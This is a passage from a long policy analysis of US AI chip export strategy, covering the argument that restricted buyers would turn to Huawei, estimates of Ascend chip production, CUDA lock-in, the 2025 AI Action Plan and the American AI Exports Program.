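David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, repeatedly argued that restricted buyers would turn to Chinese suppliers. At an investment forum in Riyadh in May 2025, he complained that the Diffusion Rule had "literally restricted the diffusion" of American technology, according to Reuters. Tom's Hardware's *White House crypto and AI adviser warns China catching up* quotes the fullest version of his argument. He predicted that if the United States was too restrictive, Americans would one day find that "Huawei is everywhere when we used to have the market to ourselves" and ask why they had not locked it in. He was talking about sales to friendly countries, and he agreed that the leading American chips should not go to China.

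Sacks also had a precedent in Huawei. Wccftech's *Chinese AI models trail U.S. by just 3 to 6 months* reports his claim that the company, though under US sanctions, had taken advantage of American regulations to sell telecoms equipment to the Gulf states. He saw Trump's visit to the region as a way to prevent the same from happening with Chinese AI chips.

The argument depends on lock-in as much as on the first lost sale, because losing a sale matters little if the buyer comes back once Washington relents. Sacks's talk of locking in the market implies that the buyer would not come back. After a refused buyer installs Huawei chips, its engineers learn Huawei's software and local developers adapt their models to it, so returning to Nvidia costs more each year.

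### How a chip platform keeps its users

Nvidia's customers write software for its chips with CUDA, a collection of programming tools and ready-made routines. Code written directly in CUDA has to be translated or rewritten to run on another company's chips. Many developers avoid this by using a framework such as PyTorch, which supports several kinds of chip, but they still need low-level code tuned to the hardware for their programs to run fast. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, illustrates the effect of this tuning by comparing two programs for running models on the same Nvidia system. One produced 1,920 tokens (fragments of text) per second per chip, and the other produced 9,228.

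Staff experience and existing equipment also make switching suppliers harder. Engineers who have spent years troubleshooting Nvidia clusters have to relearn the job on Huawei's. Data centre owners have chosen racks, cooling and network equipment to suit particular chips, and expect to use them for years. Developers also tend to write first for the platform with the most users, and the resulting software attracts more users. Epoch AI describes a similar loop between Nvidia and the leading AI companies, whose engineers push the chips to their limits and expose weaknesses that Nvidia then fixes in its software or its next design.

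Huawei first released CANN, its equivalent of CUDA, in 2018, and Epoch AI considers it far less mature than CUDA. When the Chinese company DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but DeepSeek still could not complete a training run and went back to Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software around Chinese chips as unstable, poorly documented and full of bugs.

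Lock-in counts against the backfill argument, because in 2025 it mostly kept buyers with Nvidia. A company in Riyadh or Kuala Lumpur that already used CUDA would have had to give up its own software and expertise to buy from Huawei. The argument applies better to a new buyer, such as a government building its first AI data centre with few engineers and no existing code.

Huawei has been trying to make it easier to switch from Nvidia. It designed the Ascend 950, its main chip of 2026, to support the way CUDA programs divide up their work, and it has published many components of its CANN software for others to modify. These efforts make restricted buyers more likely to turn to Huawei, but they also weaken lock-in, because programs that are easy to move from Nvidia to Huawei are probably easy to move back.

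A buyer denied American chips would turn to Huawei only if Chinese manufacturers had chips to spare and those chips were good enough for the buyer's needs. The buyer would also have to prefer them to waiting, renting computing power elsewhere or making do with less.

### Chinese chip production

Kessler testified to Congress on 12 June 2025, a month after the rescission, that Huawei would be able to make only 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). The journalist Colaco quotes him more fully, as putting capacity "at or below 200,000" and projecting that "most or all" of the chips would go to companies within China. Kessler also warned against a "false sense of security", because China was investing heavily and catching up quickly.

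By Kessler's estimate, Huawei had almost no chips to sell to buyers the Diffusion Rule might have refused. Sacks could reply that he was worried about later years. But the administration could not consistently claim both that export controls were keeping Huawei's output very low and that Huawei was ready to replace Nvidia abroad in 2025.

The estimate was probably much too low. Epoch AI later estimated that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025, four times Kessler's maximum. Part of the gap may exist because Kessler meant only what Chinese factories could make themselves. Many of the chips in Epoch's total contained processors made in Taiwan, which Huawei had obtained in 2024 through a shell company, and memory from South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix. Either way, Huawei had more chips than Congress heard about, though far fewer than the 4.5 million Nvidia sold that year.

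Epoch AI's median estimate is that Huawei will produce 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, in line with the Wall Street Journal's reported figure. Most of these chips are weaker than an H100, so together they are equivalent to about 880,000 H100s. Nvidia's expected 5.9 million chips are equivalent to 23 million H100s. Huawei would produce less than 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia, and no more than 6 per cent even at the extremes of Epoch's uncertainty ranges.

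Memory is the main obstacle. To get data quickly enough, AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which is a stack of memory chips placed beside the processor. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), published by the research firm SemiAnalysis, had already identified it as the bottleneck in September 2025. Epoch estimated Huawei's 2026 output from the number of chips each source of memory could support.

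| Chip | Source of memory | Estimated units, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Stockpiled Samsung memory and memory smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Epoch AI calls its figures for smuggling highly speculative. But the table shows that Huawei could make only about a sixth of its chips with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch expects the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of the year. With only Chinese memory, Huawei would make about one million H100 equivalents in 2028, or 1 per cent of Nvidia's output. Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030 is 12 to 18 million.

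Huawei has smaller Chinese rivals, such as Cambricon. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* covers that company's plans, but it also has trouble getting memory. Epoch puts Huawei's share of Chinese AI computing power at about 80 per cent, so its rivals add relatively little to the total.

### Sales outside China

Few exports have been confirmed. A year after reporting no Ascend sales in Malaysia, Huawei was still only considering deploying the chips in Latin America, according to Patrick's (2026) *Huawei considering deploying Ascend AI chips in Latin America, cloud chief says*. The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* reported that the company was exploring Malaysia and Egypt in September 2026.

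Eric Xu, one of Huawei's rotating chairmen, explained the delay that month. "Since we do not have enough capacity to even satisfy the demand in China," he said, Huawei had no plan for a full international expansion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* quotes the remark, along with Xu's admission that Huawei did supply limited volumes to some unnamed countries with particularly strong demand. This confirms some foreign sales but does not show how large they were. Huawei also announced that it had shipped more than 1,000 AI computing systems to over 370 customers, but Mint's *Huawei’s Plan to Become China’s Nvidia* does not divide that total between China and other countries.

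Huawei's prices and order book support Xu's account, though he had a motive for playing down exports, since large ones might have provoked Washington. The Straits Times reported that Huawei had recently raised the price of the Ascend 950DT by 60 per cent and told customers that components were scarce. A seller with unsold stock would be more likely to cut prices. DeepSeek alone planned to install at least 160,000 of these chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia, half of Epoch's estimate for all of 2026.

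The American controls on China contribute to this shortage. Chinese companies that cannot buy Nvidia's best chips compete for Huawei's, which leaves fewer for export. China is also the clearest case so far of Chinese suppliers replacing American ones. Xu thinks Ascend now has a larger share of the Chinese market than Nvidia, although Boursorama's *Huawei affirme que la demande en puces d'IA dépasse l'offre* notes that Huawei offered no data. Morgan Stanley expects Chinese suppliers to hold 86 per cent of that market in 2030, up from less than half in 2025. But Chinese buyers are close to the factories, and their government has pressed for self-sufficiency for years. Buyers in Poland or India who were refused American chips would be under less pressure to choose Huawei and would have lower priority for its chips.

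The Straits Times describes Huawei as leading a government-backed campaign to export Chinese AI technology. Chinese officials could reserve chips for a country they particularly wanted to win over, even while DeepSeek waited for its own supply. A few thousand chips would be enough for a prominent national project.

Huawei can also serve foreign customers without shipping them hardware. On 30 November 2026 it opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to overseas customers, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). TechNode did not report how many chips are available or where they are, so the launch is stronger evidence that Huawei wants overseas customers than that it has spare capacity to serve them.

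### Whether buyers would accept Huawei's chips

Nvidia's chips far outperform Huawei's. Nvidia's B300 can perform 13.5 quadrillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers, against 2 quadrillion for Huawei's Ascend 950, and Epoch AI expects the gap between the companies' best chips to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, using an earlier comparison, projects that the gap will widen from five times to seventeen times by 2027. When the Diffusion Rule was new, *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, concluded that Huawei and other Chinese firms could not take Nvidia's place "in the short term".

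These comparisons assume that the buyer can choose, but a buyer who has used up a quota can't get more American chips and would still benefit from one half as good as an H100. The gap also matters less for some tasks. When a model writes a long answer, its speed often depends on how fast the chip can read from memory. Epoch finds that the Ascend 950DT might match the B300 on this measure per dollar, assuming prices of $20,000 and $40,000 respectively. For raw calculation, the B300 offers more than three times as much per dollar. A ministry could therefore manage with Ascends to run a finished chatbot, but a company would struggle to train a frontier model on them. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese developers still rely largely on Nvidia for training.

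Huawei tries to make up for weak chips by connecting more of them. It sells systems that link 384 Ascend chips and planned to ship one with 8,192 by the end of 2026, whereas a standard Nvidia rack links 72 chips. The larger systems need much more electricity for the same work, which led Tom's Hardware to doubt that they would sell well wherever customers could get Nvidia or AMD chips. The extra electricity use is a smaller drawback in a Gulf state with cheap energy than in Germany.

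Under the BIS guidance of May 2025, anyone using an Ascend chip also risked American penalties, a serious threat to a bank or cloud company that does business in dollars or depends on American software. A customer denied American chips could often rent computing power from an American provider, within the limits of that provider's own authorisation. It could also wait, as G42 and Humain did for six months.

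Nobody knows how refused buyers would have behaved, because BIS never enforced the rule. After the Gulf agreements, the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that the hypothesis that restrictions would push middle-tier countries towards Chinese infrastructure was "about to be tested in real time". But the agreements are a poor test of how countries respond to being refused, because Washington offered Saudi Arabia and the UAE American chips. Supporters claimed that the deals had pulled both countries out of the "arms of China", a phrase quoted in Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf*, but this assumes that both would otherwise have turned to China.

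### How much China could have replaced

Epoch estimates Huawei's 2026 output at 880,000 H100 equivalents. If that is 80 per cent of Chinese output, the national total would be roughly 1.1 million.

If a middle-tier country wants 300,000 H100 equivalents that year and American rules allow it 100,000, it is 200,000 short. Huawei has published no figure for the share of Chinese output available for export, so the table shows results for three assumed shares. The last column assumes that the country gets a quarter of those exports and other buyers get the rest.

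| Share of Chinese output exported (assumed) | Exports in H100 equivalents | Shortfall filled if the country gets everything | Shortfall filled if it gets a quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 11,000 | about 6% | about 1% |
| 5% | 55,000 | about 28% | about 7% |
| 20% | 220,000 | all | about 28% |

To fill the gap, China would have to send 18 per cent of its annual output to this one country. Xu said that demand at home was unmet, so even 5 per cent for all exports seems a generous estimate. The calculation also overstates what Huawei's chips can do, because it uses their rated performance, which Huawei's software makes harder to reach in practice. Replacing the full 500,000 Nvidia chips a year in the UAE's preliminary understanding, equivalent to at least one million H100s, would have taken nearly all of China's annual output.

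China could more easily have supplied small countries. One that wanted 15,000 H100 equivalents a year would have needed about 1.4 per cent of Chinese output, but the Diffusion Rule's quota of 50,000 over three years would have covered that demand anyway. Most of the countries that China could most easily have supplied would not have run short under the rule. China would have had some room to backfill in countries with somewhat larger needs. A country that wanted 30,000 a year would have been about 13,000 short, and Beijing could have filled that gap if it cared enough about the country.

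The result depends heavily on the year. In Epoch's optimistic scenario for 2030, if Huawei alone exported 5 per cent of its output, that would be 600,000 to 900,000 H100 equivalents, enough to fill the assumed shortfall at least three times over. On these figures, a government that expects transformative AI by 2028 has little reason to worry about Chinese competition, while one that expects it in the late 2030s has strong reason to.

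### Chinese models on American chips

Chinese AI models can spread abroad without Chinese chips because anyone can run an open model on their own hardware, usually Nvidia's. BOFIT (2026), the Bank of Finland's institute for emerging economies, reported that Chinese developers had made four of the five best open-weight models. It also cited media reports that several European companies, including the German manufacturer Siemens, had been experimenting with Chinese models in their own systems. Experiments are weaker evidence than regular use, but they show that companies in allied countries with good access to American chips still find Chinese models worth trying.

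The Diffusion Rule would have done little to change this. BIS did not control open weights, and a quota on chips does not affect which model a company downloads. Repealing the quotas did not protect American models either, since a data centre in Abu Dhabi can run a Chinese model on the Nvidia chips that US officials were keen to sell it. Those officials spoke of the world adopting American AI, but other countries could adopt American chips without adopting American models.

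Users can also change models more easily than chips. A company that replaces the model behind its product must test the new one, rewrite some prompts and perhaps repeat any training it did on its own data, but it can usually keep its servers and most of its code. A company that has spent years adapting a model to its business may still be reluctant to switch.

Chinese AI models could help sell Huawei's Ascend chips if Chinese developers began to write for Ascends first. A foreign company might then choose Huawei because the model it preferred ran best on Ascends. Epoch AI thinks developers could make this change, because they are short of computing power and have good reason to help Huawei improve its software. Guo Ping, the chairman of Huawei's supervisory board, has told new employees that Ascends should be able to run every AI model, in China and beyond. For now, the leading Chinese models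 are trained largely on Nvidia chips, so their popularity abroad is a poor guide to demand for Ascends.

### The argument from early market share

Sacks's best reply to the production figures is that lock-in may begin long before Huawei can supply large orders, because a platform's success depends more on developers than on sales volume. If a few universities and start-ups in Egypt or Brazil learn Huawei's CANN software on a small cluster, they will write programs for it, train colleagues and later advise their governments on what to buy. Huawei will then already have customers when Chinese factories have chips to spare, perhaps around 2030. The cloud service that Huawei opened in November 2026 makes this more plausible, because it lets many developers share the same chips.

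Distrust could have a similar delayed effect. Xu has said that China cannot keep depending on others who decide from one day to the next whether to sell it chips, and that something slightly less advanced is better than constant uncertainty. A middle-tier government under a quota might reach the same conclusion and start planning for a second supplier years before it could replace the first.

Both replies are reasonable, but they support a narrower policy than ending the quotas altogether. The small buyers who would become the first CANN developers could each have obtained about 1,700 H100s a year under the low-volume exception. Washington could have made that route easier, or offered them cheap cloud access, while still limiting the largest clusters. Early sales alone also do not secure a market for the United States. *U.S. AI Statecraft*, from Georgetown University's CSET, argued that the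 Gulf deals would give America a lasting advantage only if it added formal oversight and a consistent international framework.

The claim about early share would gain support if customers who had started with a few Ascends ordered more when Nvidia chips were freely available, or if programmers outside China began to release new software for CANN before CUDA. Records of a buyer ordering from Huawei after Washington had refused or delayed a licence would be more direct evidence. How hard it is to switch back matters most. If foreign customers could move from Ascends back to Nvidia within months, the United States could recover its market share after a period of restriction, and Sacks's warning would be much weaker.

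## What the AI Action Plan meant by winning the race

Sacks's case for selling abroad became part of a national strategy on 23 July 2025, when the White House published *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) with the words "Winning the Race" on the cover. Sacks signed the introduction with Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state and acting national security adviser. The plan has three pillars: innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Its goals are nonbinding, as the law firm McDermott Will & Emery noted in *White House releases "America's AI Action Plan"*, so agencies still had to turn them into rules, contracts and budgets.

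The plan does not name the Diffusion Rule. The three men praised Trump for rescinding Biden's "dangerous actions on day one", but they were referring to a 2023 executive order on AI safety, since the Commerce Department did not drop the Diffusion Rule until May 2025. The plan is still the fullest official account from that summer of what the administration wanted to achieve by selling AI abroad.

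### The prize

The introduction to the AI Action Plan begins, "The United States is in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence." The three officials wrote that whoever has the "largest AI ecosystem" will set global AI standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. They gave no evidence for this, and some of these three benefits are harder to connect with an ecosystem's size than others.

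The claim about standards is plausible because of lock-in. If most of the world's developers use American chips and models, foreign companies have to make their own products compatible with them, as many already do with Nvidia's CUDA. The economic benefit comes largely from sales. The military benefit is less clear, because a hospital in Kenya that rents an American model doesn't obviously help the US armed forces. Elsewhere in the plan, the White House tied military preeminence to how aggressively the armed forces adopted AI, which would matter even without exports. On the government's website, *AI Action Plan* has "economic and security benefits" in the same sentence, which is even vaguer.

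Officials did not define an ecosystem either. It could mean computing power, the number of users, revenue, or the number of developers who build on a country's models, and the choice of measure affects which country is ahead. The United States has an enormous lead in computing power but was probably behind in open models. Chinese open-weight models were beating American ones in both capability and usage, according to Caleb Withers, a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, in its collection of staff comments on the plan, *America's AI Action Plan* (2025).

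The plan's wording gives some idea of what kind of contest it meant. The counts below include the cover, text and footnotes, but not the table of contents.

| Term | Uses | Where they occur |
|---|---|---|
| AGI | 0 | |
| Superintelligence | 0 | |
| Frontier | 13 | Ten refer to the most advanced AI models, projects or developers; the others refer to science, research and energy |
| Dominance | 8 | Two are in the name of an energy council |
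| Race | 9 | Six are in the introduction; "raced" also occurs once |

The AI Action Plan never uses the terms "AGI" or "superintelligence", so it doesn't define winning as building the first machine to reach some level of ability. The omission is not evidence that the three men thought such a machine was far off, since officials often leave speculative terms out of published strategies. Evidence of their views on timing has to come from other statements. The plan says America must have the most powerful AI systems in the world, but it also says the main obstacle to realising AI's potential is slow adoption, especially in large organisations, and no longer necessarily a shortage of models or applications. A government that believed this would want to spread existing systems as well as build better ones.

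### A race without a finish line

The AI Action Plan set no date for winning the race and named no market share or technical achievement that would count as winning. Its introduction described winning as an event that "will usher in a new golden age", but it also described dominance as something the country already had. It first mentioned a race to "achieve" dominance and, three sentences later, the need to "retain" it. In the White House's press release *White House Unveils America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Rubio also implied that America was already dominant, saying it "must continue to be the dominant force" in AI. Under that view the race has no end, because a country that already has the largest AI ecosystem could always lose that position later.

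This matters for export policy because restrictions have downsides, and a government needs some way to decide when those outweigh the benefits. Someone who accepts the critical-window argument would say, roughly, that restrictions should last until transformative AI arrives or until rivals can make their own chips. A government that wants to stay ahead indefinitely has no such stopping point. It also can't easily tell whether its strategy has failed, since a loss of market share in one year might only be temporary.

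A defender of the plan could reply that few commercial rivalries end with a final winner. Nobody expects Boeing or Airbus to win the aircraft market for good, but both can tell whether they are gaining orders. The White House also proposed ways to measure progress. Defence and intelligence agencies were to regularly compare AI adoption by American and rival national security establishments, and to collect intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models, was to assess the capabilities of American and adversary AI systems and the state of international competition.

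These comparisons would fill a gap. Vivek Chilukuri, who directs technology research at CNAS, observed that intelligence agencies typically study developments abroad while the Commerce Department studies those at home, and that the government rarely combines their findings. With better measurement, officials could tell whether the American lead was growing, but they would still have to decide how large a lead was enough.

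The Hill reported that outside observers generally thought the administration was not exaggerating the intensity of the race or the importance of winning it. *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025), a White House collection of endorsements, quotes Aaron Levie, the head of the software company Box, praising the plan's clear mission to win. The White House chose these quotations, so they are weak evidence of general opinion, and people can agree that a race is important without agreeing on how it ends.

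### The comparison with the space race

The three officials wrote that the United States and its allies must win "just like we won the space race". Computer Weekly's *US seeks 'unquestioned' AI dominance* took this to mean the Moon landing of July 1969. President John F. Kennedy gave that race a clear end point in 1961, when he committed the country to landing a man on the Moon and returning him safely before the end of the decade. The public could see on television whether the government had succeeded.

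When Kennedy made a Moon landing the goal, the Soviet Union had already launched the first satellite and the first human into orbit. If the world had agreed on either of those as the goal, the Soviet Union would have won. Kennedy chose a goal distant enough for the United States to catch up. In AI, too, the choice of goal can decide which country wins.

The Moon landing also differed in its rewards. It brought the United States great prestige, but it did not make other countries dependent on American rockets, and the Soviet Union continued to build space stations. A contest over who supplies the world's computing systems is closer to the spread of railways or mobile networks, where early suppliers can earn money and influence for decades. The Moon landing comparison therefore works better as a call for effort than as a description of what the winner gains. Even as a call for effort it fits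 imperfectly, because the government funded and ran the Moon programme, whereas officials expected private companies to do most of the work on AI.

Later in 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a national effort to use AI in science. His order again described a race for "global technology dominance", according to the text in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), but this time he compared the mission's urgency and ambition to those of the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. The Manhattan Project had a definite product and a rival who might have built it first, so it fits the critical-window argument better than a competition for customers does. However, Trump was describing the scale of a research programme, in an order on science, not exports.

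### Executive Order 14179 and the Paris speech

Much of the plan's language dates from the first weeks of Trump's second term. On 23 January 2025 he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He made "global AI dominance" the goal of US policy in order to promote human flourishing, a competitive economy and national security. He gave his advisers 180 days, until 22 July, to write an action plan for achieving that goal. The White House published the plan on 23 July.

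The plan repeats the order's three aims word for word but adds the idea of a race. It describes the order as a call to retain dominance "in this global race", although Trump's order does not use the word "race" or mention China or exports. The order dealt with domestic obstacles to AI, and much of it concerned reviewing actions taken under Biden's 2023 order.

The word does occur in another order Trump signed that day, which created a council of science advisers. The plan opens with a quotation from it, about global competitors who "race to exploit these technologies" and America's need for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". The order's full text, published in the Federal Register as *President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology* (2025), lists AI, quantum computing and advanced biotechnology. The White House replaced the last two with an ellipsis,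 which turned a general statement about science into one about AI. The original passage comes just after a line about Neil Armstrong and the Moon, so the drafters may have had the space race in mind.

Most of the plan's language about exports came from Vice President JD Vance's speech at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 11 February 2025. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *Remarks* (2025), he promised that American AI would remain the "gold standard" worldwide and that the United States would be the "partner of choice" for other countries. He also claimed that the country had every component of the "full AI stack". In the plan, officials repeated the phrase "gold standard" and presented the stack as a product to export.

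Vance combined this offer with a warning. Like Sacks, he used telecoms as his example, saying that buying cheap 5G equipment from authoritarian governments meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". He also promised to close the "pathways" by which adversaries might obtain threatening AI capabilities. The speech therefore already contained both halves of the plan's foreign policy: selling to friends and denying technology to adversaries. He too avoided the word "race", but he told delegates that the AI future would "be won by building", not by "hand-wringing about safety".

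He also promised that the most powerful AI systems would be built in the United States with chips designed and made there. This resembles the Diffusion Rule's requirement that American companies with a universal authorisation keep at least half of their computing power at home. In July the White House wrote only that America must "have" the most powerful systems, and its export proposals included no limit on location. By then Trump had announced the five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi.

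Bloomberg Government's *Vance Warns Europe Against Over-Regulation of Emerging AI* reported that European officials were pressing the administration to reverse Biden's limits on chip exports to some EU countries. Vance told the officials that America wanted to be their partner, but he did not mention the Diffusion Rule.

### The third pillar, measure by measure

The third pillar, on foreign policy, describes turning America's lead into "an enduring global alliance" and does not use the words "race" or "dominance". Of its 16 recommended actions, one concerns exports and seven concern keeping technology away from adversaries. Counting actions is a crude measure, since one export programme could matter more than several diplomatic plans, but it shows that promotion had not replaced restriction.

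**Exports to allies.** The White House proposed to sell the whole American stack, from hardware to applications and standards, to "all countries willing to join America's AI alliance". It called refusing to sell an "unforced error" that would cause these countries to turn to America's rivals. This made the backfill argument part of an official strategy, again without production figures, even though Kessler had told Congress six weeks earlier how few chips Huawei could make. The Commerce Department would invite groups of companies to propose export packages, and government lenders such as the Export-Import Bank would help arrange the deals.

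Every deal would have to meet American security requirements, but officials did not list them. They also did not explain what a country had to do to join the alliance or what would happen to one that stayed out. Governments would therefore have to ask Washington for its terms, as the Gulf states had.

**Standards and governance bodies.** A second heading concerned Chinese influence in organisations such as the United Nations and the International Telecommunication Union, which sets technical standards for telecoms. Officials complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. They also complained about burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. Their list of organisations included the G7 and the OECD, to which China does not belong, so some of these complaints were evidently about friendly governments. Officials proposed that the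 State and Commerce departments argue "vigorously" for the American approach. This is a small measure for a strategy that aims partly to set global standards, and it makes most sense if officials expected standards to depend more on market share than on negotiation.

The AI Action Plan described computing power as essential to both economic growth and new military capabilities, and called for denying it to adversaries. It thus kept the critical-window argument's premise that computing power is important. The plan also asked agencies to explore using location features on advanced chips to check that the chips were not in countries of concern.

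The AI Action Plan did not specify a technique for verifying a chip's location, but one option is to time a signal. A server at a known location sends a coded message to the chip, which signs a reply with a secret key. No signal travels faster than light, about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the server sent the message, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Replies to several servers narrow the area further. The check can reveal that a chip has been smuggled from Malaysia to Shenzhen, but not that a Chinese company is renting a chip in Malaysia over a network. This pillar of the plan included no measure against such remote access, which BIS had tried to discourage in its May guidance.

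The AI Action Plan also called for the Commerce Department to work with intelligence agencies to find out where smugglers were diverting chips. The department could then inspect more buyers in high-risk countries, especially those where its Bureau of Industry and Security had no export control officer.

The United States and its allies already restricted sales of the main machines that make advanced chips, but according to the White House, they did not control many of the components. A Chinese company that cannot buy a complete machine might buy pumps, optics or power systems and use them to build or repair one. New controls on these subsystems would slow the arrival of Chinese substitutes and make Chinese companies less likely to backfill in third countries, so an official who accepts Sacks's argument has a reason to support them.

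Controls on parts for chipmaking machines work only if other supplier countries impose them too, because Japanese and European companies make many of those parts. The White House wanted allies to adopt American controls and not to "backfill", meaning sell adversaries what American companies could not. If allies did so anyway, it recommended penalizing them with the foreign direct product rule, which extends US jurisdiction to goods made abroad with American technology, or with secondary tariffs, which punish a country for its trade with a third one.

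The AI Action Plan also proposed agreements among small groups of countries, to avoid relying only on large treaty bodies where a single member can often block a decision. These agreements would cover existing American controls and "all future controls", so an ally would be accepting restrictions that the United States had not yet written.

The AI Action Plan called for CAISI to test American frontier models, in partnership with their developers, for dangers such as help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. CAISI was also to examine adversaries' models for hidden vulnerabilities. Officials reasoned that because America led in AI, the risks in its best models were likely to be "a preview" of what adversaries would have "in the near future". If adversaries will soon have similar capabilities, the American lead is short, and testing American models can give early warning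 of these dangers but not lasting protection from them.

The last heading covers biosecurity, chiefly the screening of customers who order synthetic genetic material.

### Where exports and denial conflict

In principle the two policies support each other. Exports give Washington leverage over buyers' security and reduce their need for Chinese systems, and the revenue can pay for the next generation of chips. The rescission and the Gulf deals had foreshadowed a move away from a strategy focused mainly on restriction, and Janet Egan of CNAS saw the plan as confirming it.

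Larger exports create more opportunities for diversion. If smugglers diverted 2 per cent of the 500,000 chips a year in the UAE's preliminary understanding, they would obtain 10,000 chips. A standard Diffusion Rule quota was about 17,000 H100s a year, so the same share would be about 340. Enforcement would have to become about 30 times more effective to keep the losses equal. Big data centres are easier to inspect than hundreds of small buyers, and location checks might make diversion much harder. But officials promised only to "explore" the options for location checks, while promising to sell to every willing country.

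Pressure on allies could also undermine sales to them. Chilukuri pointed out that publicly seeking "dominance" is hard to reconcile with wanting allies to build on American technology. He wrote that foreign governments already worried about relying on American cloud companies and feared that Washington would use that reliance against them, as it had used its economic power in trade. Vance had warned in Paris that a supplier could become a master. European ministers might apply that warning to the United States as well, particularly after reading about secondary tariffs.

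The administration could answer that threats are sometimes necessary. When the Netherlands or Japan restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China, its companies lose money while every ally shares the security benefit, so each government is tempted to leave the restrictions to others. A credible threat of penalties reduces that temptation. The White House also promised to align incentives and "policy levers", and loans for export packages would benefit some buyers.

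Most of these benefits would not go to the companies that gave up sales to China, though. Export loans help a government that wants an American data centre and the American companies that build it, but not a Dutch or Japanese toolmaker that has given up Chinese customers. In the pillar, officials named penalties for allies that did not comply but no compensation for those that did. Egan thought the export initiatives would need sustained diplomatic and commercial work to rebuild America's reputation as a reliable partner.

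### Open models and security

The conflict is sharpest for open-weight models, because a seller can attach conditions to the sale of a chip but nobody can control who downloads a published model. The White House wanted America to have leading open models "founded on American values", which it thought might become global standards in parts of business and research. It also wanted to stop adversaries from "free-riding" on American innovation. But a laboratory in Beijing can download an open American model as easily as a university in Warsaw can, then run it or train it further on whatever chips it has.

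Withers's observation about Chinese models is the best reply to this objection. If Chinese open models are already better than American ones, publishing an American model of similar quality gives Chinese developers little they lack and gives everyone else an alternative. BIS had reasoned similarly when it exempted closed models less capable than the best open one. But the reply becomes weaker if American developers succeed, because an open American model well ahead of its Chinese rivals would do the most to win users and would also be the most useful for an adversary to copy.

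Officials let developers decide whether to publish their models. They asked CAISI to test frontier models for dangers, but they did not give it the power to delay a release and did not say what should happen after a worrying result. They also proposed no new export control on the weights of closed models, although the administration had stopped enforcing the one in the Diffusion Rule. Instead they wanted agencies to help developers guard against hackers and insiders. Withers noted that the government had concluded in 2024 that the evidence did not rule out restricting open weights in future, and he thought the plan arguably left that possibility open too. Any such restriction would apply only to unpublished models, since nobody can recall weights that people have already copied.

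## How the American AI Exports Program works

On 23 July 2025, the day the White House published the Action Plan, Trump signed Executive Order 14320 to carry out the plan's offer to willing countries. He gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the American AI Exports Program, in which groups of American companies assemble complete AI systems for foreign customers and US officials help to sell them.

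In the purpose clause of *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump wrote that the United States must lead in developing advanced AI and ensure that the world adopts American "technologies, standards, and governance models". He said adoption would strengthen alliances and secure "continued technological dominance". On this view, a country with the best models could still lose its position if foreign banks, hospitals and ministries built their systems on another country's models. In the policy clause, he added the aim of making other countries less dependent on AI from America's adversaries.

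The program aims to spread American technology and to reduce dependence on China, but achieving one does not always achieve the other. If a Canadian bank buys an American system that no Chinese company was competing to supply, American technology spreads but nobody becomes less dependent on China. Indonesia could reduce its dependence on China by replacing a Chinese model with a French one, but that would not spread American technology. The Commerce Department therefore needs to know which result it wants from a sale, and a long list of exports would not by itself show that the program had reduced dependence on China.

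### Five layers and their suppliers

The Commerce Department published its rules in April 2026 in *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026), a document from the International Trade Administration, its agency for promoting American exports.

Each proposal comes from a consortium, a team of companies that can have any number of members and any legal structure. One company, the anchor member, submits the proposal and deals with the government. The anchor member must be headquartered in the United States and have some experience of selling abroad, and the American subsidiary of a foreign company does not qualify. The largest supplier by value in each layer of the package must join the consortium, so a software company can't propose a package before settling on the main hardware supplier.

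| Layer | Contents | Main condition on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Hardware and infrastructure | Chips, servers, storage, networking, cloud services | Presumption in favour of packages with at least 51 per cent US content |
| 2. Data | Data pipelines and labelling systems | No member from a country of concern |
| 3. Models | AI models and systems | Owner at least 51 per cent American, with special terms for open-weight models |
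| 4. Security | Protection of the models and systems | No member from a country of concern |
| 5. Applications | Software for uses such as health care, farming or education | No member from a country of concern |

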